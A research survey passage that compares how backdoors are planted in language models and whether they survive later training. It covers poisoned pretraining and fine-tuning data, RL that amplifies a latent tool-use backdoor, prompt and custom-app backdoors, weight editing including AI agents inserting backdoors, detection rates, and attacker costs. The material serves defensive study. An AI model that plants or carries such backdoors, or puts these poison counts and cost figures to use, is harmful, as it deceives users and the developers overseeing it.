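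Other backdoors have survived later training better. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* (2026) describes a backdoor, developed by researchers at Microsoft and the Institute of Science Tokyo, that activates when an input exceeds a certain length. As few as 90 poisoned examples were enough to plant it, and it still worked about 40% of the time after substantial clean training on an unrelated task.

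Zhan and colleagues tested a more realistic sequence, in which a developer downloads a backdoored model and turns it into a coding agent. They planted a credential-stealing backdoor in three coding models with 3 billion, 7 billion and 30 billion parameters, using 2,345 poisoned examples and as many clean counterparts. They then trained each model with 3,000 steps of SFT on a separate set of 5,000 clean task records. The ASR fell from 100% to 8%, 20% and 7% respectively. More training on the same records lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's ASR further, but not to zero.

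An ASR of 20% may be enough for an attacker whose trigger comes up often. Real attempts are not fully independent, but if they were, ten of them would give an 89% chance of at least one success, and even an ASR of 7% would give a 52% chance.

The largest model's 7% ASR is weak evidence about a backdoor that a careful attacker would release, because the model lost most of its ability when the researchers planted the backdoor. Beforehand, it solved 34% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, and afterwards it solved 7%. The developer's training did not restore the lost ability, and few developers would deploy such a model.

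### Examples that contradict the payload

A developer who knows the payload can weaken a backdoor with far less data. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned two backdoored versions of GPT-3.5-turbo, which switched to German when the prompt contained the trigger, on German questions with English answers. One version had been trained on 90 poisoned examples and the other on 180, each in a dataset of 10,000. Between 50 and 100 corrective examples greatly weakened the backdoor, and 100 or more brought the ASR below 30%, though not to zero.

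Correcting the model therefore took about as many examples as the attack. The same approach worked on Pythia, where 2,000 corrective examples brought the attack success rate almost to zero. The result was the same when the model was instruction-tuned on 52,000 general examples beforehand.

Souly and colleagues call this "simulated alignment", meaning that the German answers stand in for harmful behaviour and the corrective examples for safety training. But the corrective examples trained the model against the exact payload, answering in German. A real developer does not know the payload and would have no reason to include examples against an unwanted change of language. The experiment is a fair model of safety training only for payloads that safety training already covers, such as compliance with harmful requests.

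The GPT-3.5 backdoor may also have been unusually fragile. Souly and colleagues think that OpenAI's service probably used a method like LoRA, which would have confined the backdoor to a small number of weights.

The effect of clean examples also depends on when they appear in training. Clarke and colleagues found that clean examples can help a backdoor form when they are mixed with poisoned ones. After the poisoned examples stop, there are no triggered examples to contrast with the clean ones, so the same kind of clean data can only move the model back towards normal behaviour.

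### Which payloads outlast safety training

Zhang and colleagues tested whether backdoors planted during pretraining survive ordinary safety training that does not target them. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data for models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters, then turned each model into a chatbot through SFT and preference optimisation, using public datasets of helpful and harmless answers.

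Whether the backdoor survived depended on its payload. Models with the gibberish backdoor still produced gibberish on up to 100% of triggered prompts, and their answers without the trigger were indistinguishable from a clean model's. Another backdoor, which made the model repeat its prompt and could expose an operator's private instructions, also survived. In models with more than 1 billion parameters, it revealed more of the prompt than a hand-written attack did on clean models, although the smallest model revealed slightly less. A third kind of poison had no trigger and made models favor certain products or false claims. This bias survived too.

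The backdoor for harmful compliance did not survive safety training. Afterward, the poisoned models were no more likely than clean ones to give unsafe answers when the trigger was present. Of the four payloads, only this one conflicted with the safety data, which consists largely of refusals and harmless replies to harmful requests.

That may not be the whole explanation, because the trigger still often made the poisoned models produce incoherent text, which a clean model did not do with the same prompt. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models, which they trained on only about 5% of the available text, were too weak to combine the trigger with a coherent harmful answer. A more capable model might manage it, so the result does not show that safety training would remove such a backdoor from a frontier model.

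A gibberish backdoor that survives SFT and preference optimisation may need no more than about six times as much poisoned text as one that only has to last until the end of pretraining. Zhang and colleagues tried four poisoning rates between 0.0001% and 0.1%. The backdoor was about as effective at 0.01% as at 0.1%, and the lowest rate at which it clearly survived was 0.001%, or 1 million tokens. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, the minimum for planting a gibberish backdoor was between 100 and 250 documents, or 168,000 to 420,000 tokens. The two groups used different documents and tests, so the sixfold figure is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. Measured in documents, the increase could be larger, because Zhang and colleagues' poisoned dialogues were probably much shorter.

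### Whether backdoors last longer in larger models

The best-known evidence comes from Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents: Training Deceptive LLMs that Persist Through Safety Training*. They fine-tuned Anthropic's Claude models to produce one of two backdoor payloads, a hostile phrase or code with security flaws. As Souly and colleagues summarise, both backdoors persisted through standard safety training, particularly in larger models and in models that reasoned in a hidden chain of thought. SFT was the most effective countermeasure, especially in smaller models. According to Zhan and colleagues, the flawed-code backdoor also survived RL that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers. In one configuration, the rate of flawed code rose slightly, which Hubinger and colleagues thought might be noise or a result of the model becoming more capable.

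These backdoors were planted after pretraining, with large amounts of malicious fine-tuning data. Zhang and colleagues consider this a key limitation, since it is unclear whether a real attacker could get access between pretraining and safety training. The objection is strong if the question is whether a few hundred web pages can produce a lasting backdoor. It matters less for an attacker who publishes a model, since they can fine-tune it on as much malicious data as they like before somebody else adds safety training.

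Other evidence on model size is mixed. Hu, Hu and colleagues found that a command-running backdoor planted during pretraining had a higher ASR after clean training in larger models. Zhang and colleagues saw the same trend with prompt repetition, but not with their other payloads. In Zhan and colleagues' coding agents, the middle-sized model kept the most of its backdoor, although damage to the largest model makes that comparison unreliable. Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend for backdoored preferences between companies, which faded more in larger models. Size may also affect how strongly a model initially learns the backdoor, and most of these studies cannot separate that effect from how well the backdoor lasts.

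### Reinforcement learning that strengthens a backdoor

RL has usually had little effect on the ASR of backdoored agents. In Zhan and colleagues' main test, 150 steps of RL on clean coding tasks changed the ASR from 8% to 7% in the smallest model and from 7% to 8% in the largest, and left it at 20% in the third. When they placed the trigger at the earliest possible point in a task, the largest model's ASR rose from 6% to 12%, or six more successes in 100 tests. They say it is unresolved whether such increases would recur. The ASR of Syros and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter coding agent also changed little, from 94.8% to 96.2% over 12 steps. Zhan and colleagues report that Boisvert and colleagues also found that RL improved agents' work on clean tasks and hardly changed the ASR.

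One likely reason a backdoor survives RL on clean tasks is that the trigger never appears in them. The model therefore never produces the payload during this training, so the reward neither reinforces nor penalizes it.

By contrast, RL can strengthen a backdoor when the payload helps the model earn rewards. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (Zhang, November 2026) reports an attack on Qwen3-8B and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 in which poisoned SFT data taught the models to consult an outside tool that the attacker controlled. After SFT, they almost never did so (0% to 0.2% ASR). After ordinary RL, the ASR was 40% to 98% on inputs like those in the RL training and 13% to 30% on held-out inputs. The attacker did not change the RL data, reward or training procedure.

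The attacker can set up the tool to return correct answers every time. A model that consults it therefore scores higher than one that works through the problem alone, and RL reinforces whatever scores higher. A simple calculation shows how a rare behaviour can take over. Let p be the probability that the model consults the tool, R_t its average reward when it does, and R_o its average reward when it relies on its own work. Its overall average is

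R = p·R_t + (1 − p)·R_o

Suppose training adjusts a score z, with p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The slope that training follows is then

dR/dz = p(1 − p)(R_t − R_o)

The slope is positive as long as the tool does better than the model, so p keeps rising. If the tool is always right and the model alone is right 40% of the time, the slope is about 0.0012 at p = 0.2% and 0.15 at p = 50%. It is about 125 times as large at 50% because the model tries the tool more often and so gets more rewards for using it. The slope would be smaller on easy tasks, where the model earns nearly full reward without the tool.

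If p were exactly zero, the slope would also be zero, and RL would have nothing to reinforce. But p can be above zero even when the measured ASR is 0%. A model that consults the tool in 0.05% of attempts would probably not do so in a test of 100 prompts, but would do so about five times in 10,000 RL attempts.

*As Student Rollouts Continue, Visual Backdoors Keep Growing* (2026) describes a similar loop in distillation, where a student model learns from a teacher. The models handled images as well as text, and the payload was a refusal to answer. In one form of distillation, the student writes its own answers and the teacher corrects them. With little poison, the student began refusals so rarely that the ASR stayed near zero for the whole run. Once refusals became common enough, each one gave the teacher more chances to reinforce the behaviour, and the ASR rose quickly. Students that copied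 the teacher's answers directly learned the backdoor earlier. Such a feedback loop therefore needs a minimum amount of poison to start, which can be less than the amount that gives a high ASR straight away.

An attacker normally has to supply enough poison to make the payload reliable and then hope that later training does not undo it. In this case, the attacker only has to plant a weak tendency, and the victim's RL run, which can be expensive, makes it reliable. The poison counts in studies of SFT would overstate what such an attacker needs, because they are the amounts needed for a high ASR immediately after fine-tuning.

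The attacker must also keep the tool running throughout the victim's training and supply correct answers, perhaps to many thousands of queries. The attack fails if the training environment cannot reach outside servers. It also requires a payload that raises the reward, which gibberish or a command that steals passwords would not do.

While the RL is running, the attacker can use the tool to influence what the model learns. Zhang (2026) found that the tool's responses could instil lasting biases, such as a preference for a brand, which the deployed model showed even when it made no tool calls. Models that screen for harmful content did not flag the attack. The language models Zhang tested as auditors had a precision of 4.5% at best, or about 21 false alarms for every correct one. A developer who tests for backdoors only after SFT would see almost nothing, so Zhang recommends monitoring behaviour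 during and after RL.

### Why there is no single survival factor

The table compares the studies. Where one tested several payloads or kinds of later training, each has its own row.

| Study | Stage poisoned | Payload | Model size | Later training | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Pretraining, resumed | Switch to German | 6.9 billion | Clean pretraining, 1,700 steps or more | Near 100% | Slow decline |
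| Souly and colleagues | Start of fine-tuning | Harmful compliance | 8 billion | 100,000 harmless examples | Varied with poison count | Near 0% |
| Souly and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Switch to German | GPT-3.5-turbo, undisclosed | 100 corrective examples | Over 80% | Under 30% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Pretraining | Gibberish | 0.6 to 7 billion | SFT, preference optimisation | No rate reported | Up to 100% |
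| Zhang and colleagues | Pretraining | Harmful compliance | 0.6 to 7 billion | SFT, preference optimisation | No rate reported | No clear difference from clean models |
| Hubinger and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Hostile phrase or flawed code | Several Claude models | SFT, RL | Backdoor active | Still active, more so in larger models |
| Hu, Hu and colleagues | Pretraining | Running a command | 4 billion | Preference optimisation, RL | 92.0% (any of 32) | 92.7% (any of 32) |
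| Zhan and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Stealing credentials | 3, 7 and 30 billion | SFT | 100% | 8%, 20% and 7% |
| Zhan and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Stealing credentials | 3, 7 and 30 billion | RL, after the SFT | 8%, 20% and 7% | 7%, 20% and 8% |
| Syros and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Harmful tool call | 4 billion | RL, 12 steps | 94.8% | 96.2% |
| Zhang (2026) | Fine-tuning | Consulting the attacker's tool | 8 billion; Claude Haiku 4.5, undisclosed | RL | 0% to 0.2% | 40% to 98%, or 13% to 30% on held-out inputs |

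How the later training relates to the payload explains much of the disagreement. Backdoors survived poorly when the new data contradicted the payload, lasted when the data was unrelated to it, and strengthened when the reward favoured it. The backdoor that made Llama comply with harmful requests is an exception, since training on harmless instructions alone removed it. Meta had already trained that model to refuse such requests, so the poisoned examples may have only weakly overridden that training.

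The studies also differ in how much later training they apply, and twelve steps of RL are a much weaker test than 100,000 fine-tuning examples. They define success differently as well. Zhang and colleagues count an attack as persistent if it has any measurable effect compared with a clean model, while Zhan and colleagues require the exact malicious command in a single attempt. The same backdoor behavior could therefore pass the first test and nearly fail the second.

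There is no known single factor by which to multiply a poison count to account for later training. The ratio of ASR after later training to ASR before it ranges from almost zero to 200 or more in Zhang's 2026 experiments, and is about one for most RL. Even a reliable ratio would not be enough to calculate how much more poison an attacker needs, because ASR does not rise in proportion to the poison count. In Souly and colleagues' Llama experiment, no amount of poison they tried at the start of training produced a backdoor that survived 100,000 clean examples. In Zhang and colleagues' gibberish experiment, the attacker could have used a tenth of the poison with about the same result.

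An attacker can find out how much poisoned data a backdoor needs in a particular case only by doing a trial run of both the poisoning and the later training. This is feasible for someone who publishes an 8-billion-parameter model and can guess how users will fine-tune it. Someone who plants poisoned text on the web would have to imitate a commercial developer's supervised fine-tuning, preference data and RL, most of which the developer keeps secret.

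## Attacks that need little or no training

Hu and colleagues also argue that attacks through the prompt are efficient because they require no training. An attacker who can change the weights can skip most of the training by editing a small number of them directly. Both approaches save compute, but the savings are often small because LoRA fine-tuning can already plant a backdoor for under a dollar.

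### Backdoors in the prompt

A model processes its whole prompt each time it answers, so planted text works for as long as it stays in the prompt. *BadChain* (Xiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) puts a backdoor into a prompt's worked examples. The attacker alters some of the examples by adding a trigger to the question and an extra step to the working, which makes the answer wrong. If the user's question also contains the trigger, the model usually copies the extra step. In the arithmetic tests, that step multiplied the correct result by a fixed number.

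The average ASR over six sets of reasoning problems was 77% for Llama-2, 85% for GPT-3.5, 87% for Google's PaLM 2 and 97% for GPT-4. An older attack that changed the answers in the examples but added no reasoning step never exceeded 18%. Deciding how many of the examples to alter took only 20 test questions.

These rates mostly measure whether the planted step appears. Producing the attacker's intended wrong answer is harder, because the model first has to solve the problem correctly. In one comparison on competition mathematics, Llama-2 and GPT-4 both had an ASR of 82%, but Llama-2 gave the intended wrong answer to 5% of the questions and GPT-4 to 47%.

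Other attacks use customised apps. Services such as OpenAI's GPT Store let anyone specialise a general chatbot by writing instructions for it, then share the resulting app. People who use such an app usually cannot see its instructions (*Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding*, 2026). *Instruction Backdoor Attacks Against Customized LLMs* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack in which the app's maker hides a rule in the instructions that makes the app give a chosen answer when the input has a certain word, sentence structure or topic.

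They tested this on six models that sorted short texts into categories. With a word as the trigger, the ASR was 100% on all six models for spam detection and between 82% and 100% for judging film reviews. Random guessing between two labels would score 50%. Clean accuracy usually changed little, although Claude 3's fell from 94% to about 85% on spam. A fixed label is one of the easiest payloads, so these results are weak evidence about harder ones.

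In Guo, Shi and colleagues' *DarkMind* (2025), the app's hidden instructions contain a rule that applies when a certain kind of step or word appears in the model's own reasoning, so the trigger does not have to appear in the user's question. The rule may change the reasoning from that point on, or add further steps after the model reaches a correct result. Guo, Shi and colleagues report an ASR above 93.8% in several kinds of reasoning task on OpenAI's o1. The attacker has less control over when the backdoor activates, since ordinary questions can set it off.

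Both of these app-based attacks are among the survey's passive methods that involve no training.

### When training becomes cheaper than prompting

Zhang, Li and colleagues argue that attacks through training are slow, use many resources and suit only one task, whereas the maker of an app can switch tasks by writing a new instruction. But the extra text in a prompt has a cost too, because the model has to process it with every request. Suppose that training a backdoor costs F dollars, that a prompt attack adds t tokens to each request, and that each token costs p dollars. The two attacks have cost the same after

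N = F / (t × p)

requests. At an assumed price of $2 per million input tokens, a hidden instruction of 100 tokens costs $0.0002 per request and a set of worked examples with 1,000 tokens costs $0.002. The table compares these with three of the fine-tuning attacks whose costs researchers have published or that can be estimated from their GPU time.

| Fine-tuning attack | One-time cost | Break-even with 100 extra tokens | Break-even with 1,000 extra tokens |
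|---|---|---|---|
| AutoBackdoor, short answers | $0.32 | 1,600 requests | 160 requests |
| ProjectDiscovery's coding agent, final run | $8 | 40,000 | 4,000 |
| Foerster and colleagues' corrupted reasoning | $260 | 1.3 million | 130,000 |

A hidden instruction also uses tokens on requests that don't activate it. If 1% of requests contain the trigger and the ASR is 90%, the attack succeeds once every 111 requests, and each success costs about two cents. With 1,000 extra tokens, each success costs 22 cents, so the cheapest fine-tuning attack would pay for itself after the second success.

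This calculation assumes that the attacker pays for the requests. In an app store, the platform runs the model and recovers the cost from its users, so the attacker pays nothing however many people use the app. Worked examples can also cost less than the table assumes, because if the user's prompt would have included examples anyway, only the alterations to them add tokens.

Hu and colleagues are therefore right that prompt attacks avoid the cost of training, but that cost is tiny for a small open-weight model. Prompt attacks have a bigger advantage against commercial models whose weights are secret, such as GPT-4, because anyone can write a prompt for these models but nobody outside the company can publish an altered copy.

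### Weaker results and a different kind of access

Hu and colleagues attribute the unstable effects and lower attack success rate of prompt attacks to competition between a few poisoned examples and everything the model learned in training. They add that active attacks transfer poorly between models, datasets and tasks.

A later test of BadChain in *BackdoorLLM* supports these results. The benchmark used the full problem sets, whereas Xiang and colleagues had tested on samples. The table averages the benchmark's results over the same six kinds of problem.

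| Model | Average ASR | Lowest and highest ASR | Intended wrong answer, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 7 billion | 42% | 1% to 95% | 13% |
| Llama-2, 13 billion | 50% | 10% to 89% | 22% |
| Llama-2, 70 billion | 42% | 9% to 95% | 21% |
| Llama-3, 8 billion | 56% | 5% to 96% | 29% |
| Llama-3, 70 billion | 63% | 23% to 99% | 50% |

In Xiang and colleagues' own tests on Llama-2, with the same type of trigger and ordinary step-by-step prompting, the ASR averaged 72%. *BackdoorLLM* identifies their model as the 70-billion-parameter version, which averaged only 42% in the benchmark's test. In that test, BadChain worked better on the larger of the two Llama-3 models, but the largest Llama-2 model had about the same average ASR as the smallest. These results only partly support the benchmark's conclusion that BadChain works better on larger models.

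Small changes to a prompt can also make the attack fail most of the time. On school arithmetic, GPT-4's ASR was 97% when the trigger came at the end of the question, as it did in the worked examples. It fell to 10% when the trigger came at the beginning and to 6% when it came in the middle. On some of the other tasks, the trigger's position hardly mattered.

Poor transfer matters less here than for a trained backdoor, because an attacker who moves to another model has to rewrite some text and test it on a few dozen questions, which costs pennies.

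A more serious limit is that BadChain's attacker must be able to change the user's prompt, either by running a service that writes prompts for people or by intercepting their messages. Guo, Shi and colleagues consider this requirement so demanding that they call such attacks largely theoretical. Someone who can rewrite a person's messages can probably also harm that person in simpler ways, such as by altering the replies.

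The maker of a customised app has to attract users, but does not have to intercept anything. OpenAI said in 2024 that people had made more than 3 million custom versions of ChatGPT, so a new one has many competitors. It also has to pass OpenAI's review. Guo, Shi and colleagues say that DarkMind got past the platform's safeguards, though they did not release their app to the public.

A prompt is also easier to inspect than a model's weights. The platform can read an app's instructions, and deleting them removes the backdoor for every user. Hu and colleagues note that someone who checks the prompt is likely to find the poisoned examples.

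### Editing a few weights

Researchers had already found ways to change single facts in a language model, such as who runs a company, by altering the weights of a few layers. *BadEdit* (Li, Li et al., 2024) adapted these methods to plant backdoors. The table compares BadEdit with full fine-tuning on a single A100, for a payload that makes the model label reviews as negative.

| Model | Method | Examples | Time | GPU memory | ASR |
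|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 1.5 billion | BadEdit | 15 | 2 minutes | 10 GB | 100% |
| GPT-2 XL, 1.5 billion | Full fine-tuning | 15 | 3 minutes | Not reported | 74% |
| GPT-2 XL, 1.5 billion | Full fine-tuning | 67,349 | 2.2 hours | 60 GB | 99% |
| GPT-J, 6 billion | BadEdit | 15 | 6 minutes | 32 GB | 100% |
| GPT-J, 6 billion | Full fine-tuning | 67,349 | 4.5 hours | 70 GB | Over 99% |

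BadEdit saves less than a comparison with fine-tuning on 67,349 examples suggests, because an attacker can fine-tune on far fewer. AutoBackdoor's LoRA training took 5.5 minutes for a model with 8 billion parameters, about as long as BadEdit took for one with 6 billion. BadEdit's advantages are that it needs less data and does less damage to the model's other abilities. Full fine-tuning on 15 examples cut GPT-2 XL's score on an unrelated set of questions by a quarter, while BadEdit left it almost unchanged.

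The count of 15 does not include 100,000 passages of Wikipedia text. The method uses statistics from these passages to help preserve what the model already knows. This adds little work, because the text is public and other researchers had already computed the statistics.

### Whether large models resist editing

*BackdoorLLM* tested BadEdit on newer models and found it much weaker. For prompts without worked examples, the table shows the ASR with the trigger and, in brackets, how often the same output appeared without the trigger.

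| Model | Sentiment label | News topic label | Slanted opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion | 99.5% (58.9%) | 98.6% (27.5%) | 90.3% (38.2%) |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 88.6% (51.0%) | 85.9% (34.1%) | 40.5% (45.5%) |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 60.7% (48.1%) | 57.0% (31.7%) | 50.8% (44.3%) |

The trigger had almost no effect on the two Llama models when the payload was a slanted opinion. According to the benchmark, this is because larger models have redundant parameters, which makes it harder to find and change the weights that would link the trigger to the payload.

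*BackdoorLLM* did not test this explanation, and its results fit the explanation poorly. Llama-3-8B is only slightly larger than Llama-2-7B, yet its ASR for sentiment labels was 28 percentage points lower. The *BadEdit* paper reports an ASR for sentiment labels of 98% on Llama-2-7B and 99% on Llama-2-13B. It appears to have used the base models, whereas *BackdoorLLM* used versions trained for chat and kept the attack's original settings, which may not suit newer models. There is still some evidence that size matters, because with 5 to 11 examples BadEdit worked considerably better on the 1.5-billion-parameter model than on the 13-billion-parameter one, although 15 examples were enough for both.

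To test this properly, researchers would need to edit base models of several sizes from one family, using the same examples and the best layers for each size. If redundancy is the obstacle, the attack success rate (ASR) should fall as the models grow, and editing more layers should raise it again. Researchers could also measure redundancy directly by switching off parts of a model and recording how little its predictions change. They could then compare two models of the same size, where the more redundant one should be harder to edit. Editing both the base and chat versions of one model would show how much of the resistance to editing comes from chat training.

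### Lazarus

*Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes Lazarus, a neuron-editing technique from Microsoft that reuses dormant neurons, which have almost no effect on the model's ordinary predictions. Such neurons are plentiful. In models with 8 billion and 27 billion parameters, the researchers could switch off 128 neurons in the last layer with very little effect. Redundancy may therefore hinder an attacker who tries to overwrite existing associations, as BadEdit does, but help one who builds on unused parts of the model.

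The payload was a command that a software agent would run. In Nemotron-Terminal-8B, an Nvidia model for command-line work, changing seven neurons gave an ASR of 98.8% with 23 examples. In Qwen3.6-27B, changing six neurons gave only 51.0% with 23 examples and 83.7% with 2,393. The larger model therefore seems to have needed more data, not more neurons, to recognise the trigger reliably, but the models come from different families, so size may not be the cause. The payload never appeared in tests without the trigger.

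These figures come from a version of Lazarus that refines the edited weights with a few hundred training steps. The steps adjust only six or seven neurons, so the attack needs far less compute than fine-tuning, though slightly more than an attack "without model training" would. The backdoor also depended on the agent's command format. When the researchers tested one edited model in a format it had not been fitted to, it produced exactly the right action 40% of the time.

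### TrojanMaxxing

Editing weights by hand takes expertise, which may be a bigger obstacle for an attacker than compute. In *TrojanMaxxing*, Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) instead asked AI agents, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2, to insert backdoors without any training into vision-language models, which take images and text as input. The trigger was an image change too faint for a person to notice.

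Three of the five target models screen images for unsafe content, and the payload was a verdict of "safe". The other two answer questions about documents, and the payload was a fixed string. All five models have fewer than 5 billion parameters.

| Task | ASR | Agent fees per completed run |
|---|---|---|
| Screening images | 93% to 100% | $9.80 to $29.12 |
| Reading documents | 78% to 100% | $10 and $21 |

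The models' performance on clean images hardly changed. Each completed run on the screening models took 1 to 2.5 hours on an A100, which would add $2 to $6 at $2.50 an hour. Anthropic's safety filters stopped one run after it had cost $8.34.

The method needs 2,200 to 3,600 forward passes, in which the model processes an input without learning from it. One LoRA pass over AutoBackdoor's 1,100 examples takes about as much arithmetic as 2,200 forward passes over the same examples, although Dabholkar and colleagues describe the method as needing much less compute than training. Including the agent's fees, TrojanMaxxing costs at least 30 times as much as AutoBackdoor, although the two attacked different kinds of model. The attacker needs less skill and data, because the agents worked out the edits themselves and the screening attacks used only 100 images.

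In most cases, the edited models also worked badly on ordinary images after being compressed to 4-bit or 8-bit numbers, which many people do to run models on cheaper hardware. A user who compressed one of these models would soon notice the problem, because compressed versions of the original models still worked. In some cases, the backdoor survived compression.

### Detecting edited weights

An AI agent that could read only the weights identified all seven models backdoored by TrojanMaxxing and raised no false alarms on clean ones. Seven is a small sample, and a method that catches two-thirds of such models would catch all seven about 6% of the time.

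Zeng and colleagues tested detection of Lazarus more thoroughly. A detector built by an AI agent caught 91.4% of edited models without using the original model for comparison, and wrongly flagged 9.7% of clean ones. If one in 1,000 models on a public repository had such a backdoor, the detector would raise about 106 false alarms for every backdoored model it correctly identified.

One of the researchers told Help Net Security that reliable detection requires comparing a model's weights with the original weights, as Microsoft recommends. This takes little compute, since it mostly consists of subtracting one set of weights from the other.

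### The routes side by side

The table compares these attacks with those that use training. The dollar figures exclude wages, and the data amounts are those that worked in published experiments, which are not always the minimum.

| Route | Attacker's compute | Data | Access needed | Users one success reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning and publishing a model | Usually under $100; about $260 for one attack on reasoning | From 40 poisoned examples to over 12,000, depending on the payload | A place to publish, and people willing to use the model | Everyone who runs that model or adapter |
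| Poisoning fine-tuning data | Almost none, because the victim trains the model | 50 to 90 examples for a change of language; about 1,200 for reliable harmful actions on unfamiliar projects | A dataset the developer chooses, or a job supplying examples | All users of every model trained on the data |
| Poisoning pretraining data | Almost none, apart from rehearsals at about $75 to $14,000 | 250 documents for gibberish; about 500,000 for running a command | Web text that survives collection and filtering | All users of the model, and perhaps of several developers' models |
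| Editing weights | From a few cents of GPU time to about $35 with an AI agent | 15 to about 2,400 examples | Permission to change a model in use, or people willing to use an edited copy | Everyone who runs the edited copy |
| Attacking through the prompt | A few test requests, then a fraction of a cent per use, which the platform or user often pays | One instruction or a handful of worked examples | Control of the user's prompt or of a customised app | One user at a time for intercepted prompts; everyone who uses the app |
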